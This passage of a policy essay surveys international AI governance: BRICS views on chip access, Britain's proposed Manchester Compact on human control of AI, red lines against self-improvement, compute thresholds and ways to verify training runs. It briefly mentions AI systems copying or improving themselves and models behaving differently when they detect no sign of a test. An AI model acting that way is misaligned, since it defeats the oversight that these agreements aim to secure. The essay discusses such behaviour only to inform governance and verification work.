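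The governments divide differently over access to technology. China's position is the most combative. In its 2022 paper on AI ethics, China asked states to oppose "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", a reference to American restrictions on chip sales. The BRICS leaders wanted cooperation to ease access to "AI technology and critical components". President Lula of Brazil said at the Rio summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, Brazilian presidency of BRICS).

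The Gulf states can buy American chips that China cannot. According to a headline carried by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the United States relaxed its chip controls for the Emirates after they supported it in the conflict with Iran. A government that has just gained better access to American chips has an obvious reason not to join a Chinese organisation in the same month, though none of the three absentees necessarily stayed out for that reason.

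Poorer countries also fear that safety rules will keep them out of the market. The BRICS leaders did not want the writing of standards to create "barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies". For example, if an agreement made every developer pay five million dollars for safety tests, this would add 0.5% to the costs of a laboratory that spends a billion dollars on a model, but 50% to those of a Brazilian company that spends ten million.

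Drafters can deal with that by exempting small models. A cap on the largest ones raises a harder problem, because countries that already have powerful systems would keep them while the rest could never catch up. India has refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 for a similar reason, and it would surely see the similarity. A defender of a cap can answer that an uncontrollable system would also harm poor countries, which have fewer means of protecting themselves. This is a good argument if the danger is real, but poor countries would have to trust a judgement about the danger made largely by countries that are ahead.

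### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His reason was that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

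The Compact would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can "tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The central principle should be easy for the five G20 members among the six to accept. It matches China's Norms almost word for word, so China could sign without changing any of its rules. The word "we" in the first of the four parts also leaves open the old question of whether the user, the company or the state steps in.

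Independent checking would be a new commitment for these governments under the Compact. The BRICS statement mentions "independent audit mechanisms", but only for bias. In India, the ministry has stressed that its Guidelines create no independent audits, and China's ethics committees sit inside the companies they review. Reporting incidents would also be a real concession if a developer had to tell foreign governments, which might learn a good deal about its models from an honest report.

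Britain has no dedicated AI law and plans to seek the international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other governments may fairly ask why they should accept checks that Britain has not yet imposed at home. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that in September Burnham was presenting the country as an honest broker. Britain can offer expertise. Its AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its services to other countries.

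The Institute advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). A government that promised in 2027 that humans would always retain control would therefore be promising something no developer yet knows how to demonstrate.

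Agreement would also be politically difficult. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising an early December Politico article, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia would each have to agree. Its declarations are not legally binding.

### Washington, Beijing and the red lines

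The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and produced the statement on nuclear weapons six months later. Their contacts in 2026 have not led to a comparable statement on advanced AI. On 1 October, Brazil's Senate news service reported that AI regulation had been ruled out at a meeting between the two countries. In November, according to the American account, Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons.

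Chinese officials have often said that they want an agreement. In a January 2025 speech at Davos, included in MIRI's collection, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In 2023 the foreign ministry supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. But offering talks commits a government to little, and Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of China's safety framework was meant mainly for domestic use and did not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

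PolicyCN's Chinese institute names six areas where cooperation is still feasible, including AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. That may be the easiest place to start, because neither government benefits if a terrorist obtains a pathogen. Each may, however, benefit from having a more capable model of its own, even one that is harder to control.

Scientists have proposed more exact limits than diplomats have. In March 2024 a group that included Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, or things that no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits, and on ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Less than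 a month before that deadline, none of the joint texts contains such a limit.

A red line against self-improvement is clearer than a call for "human control", but it is still not clear enough. It leaves open whether a model is improving itself when an engineer approves all its changes to its successor's code without reading them.

### From a principle to an agreement

Suppose the G20 adopted Burnham's sentence word for word, and a laboratory with 20,000 advanced chips then trained a new model. The sentence lacks five things an agreement would need for anyone to decide whether the laboratory had complied.

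The usual proposal for defining the systems covered is a threshold of computing power. If each chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, the laboratory reaches 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 145 days. MIRI has drafted a treaty with a cap of 10^24, which the same laboratory would reach in a day and a half. Either number is easy to check against an electricity bill but hard to keep up to date, because better methods produce the same ability with less computing. A laboratory could also train two models just under the limit and combine them.

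For each system, the agreement should name one organisation as the controller, and a post in that organisation whose holder may stop the system without the sales department's permission.

One possible test would require the controller to shut down every copy it runs within ten minutes, on a day the inspector chooses. This would show whether the switch works, but not whether the model behaves the same way when it detects no sign of a test.

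**Inspection.** Someone from outside has to see the test, or at least reliable records of it.

Cutting off the supply of advanced chips is the obvious penalty, but the threat would have little force against China and Russia, which already face such restrictions. Offering access to chips in return for accepting inspectors might work better, and would address the demand for "critical components" in the BRICS statement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange of civilian technology for inspections.

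### Could anyone check?

Researchers have made more progress on inspection than the joint texts suggest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. If one method fails or a government defeats it, another may still detect the violation. But many of the devices do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against someone determined to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) gives a somewhat more optimistic assessment, arguing that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology.

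In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how an inspector could check a training run without watching all of it. The laboratory saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy, which reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. Later the inspector picks some intervals at random. The laboratory hands over the saved copy and the training data for each, and the inspector repeats that part of the training on trusted machines. If the result differs, the laboratory has lied about the training.

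The inspector doesn't need to repeat much of the run. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the laboratory has falsified 20 of them to hide forbidden training. If the inspector repeats 50, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about 64 per cent. With 200, it is almost 99 per cent. Repeating 200 intervals still takes a fifth of the original computing, and the laboratory has to trust that its data will stay secret. The method also cannot find a second run in an undeclared building, which is why the other proposals involve counting chips.

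All these techniques show how a laboratory used its computers, but not whether people can control the resulting model. An agreement on the size of training runs is therefore much closer to being verifiable than one on "human control".

None of the six governments has accepted outside inspection of its AI developers, and none of the joint texts provides for it. They do not oppose inspection in principle, since all six belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets international inspectors into chemical plants, including private ones, and allows a member to demand an inspection of another at short notice. Developers are also used to giving access to officials of their own state. Russia's draft rules would give a state institute unlimited access to any model whose developer sought official approval.

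Foreign testers already examine some Chinese models without needing anyone's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published. China's preference for open models makes its systems easier to inspect than most American ones, at least after release. But testers learn nothing from a released model about the stronger one the company is training, which an agreement on self-improving AI would have to cover.
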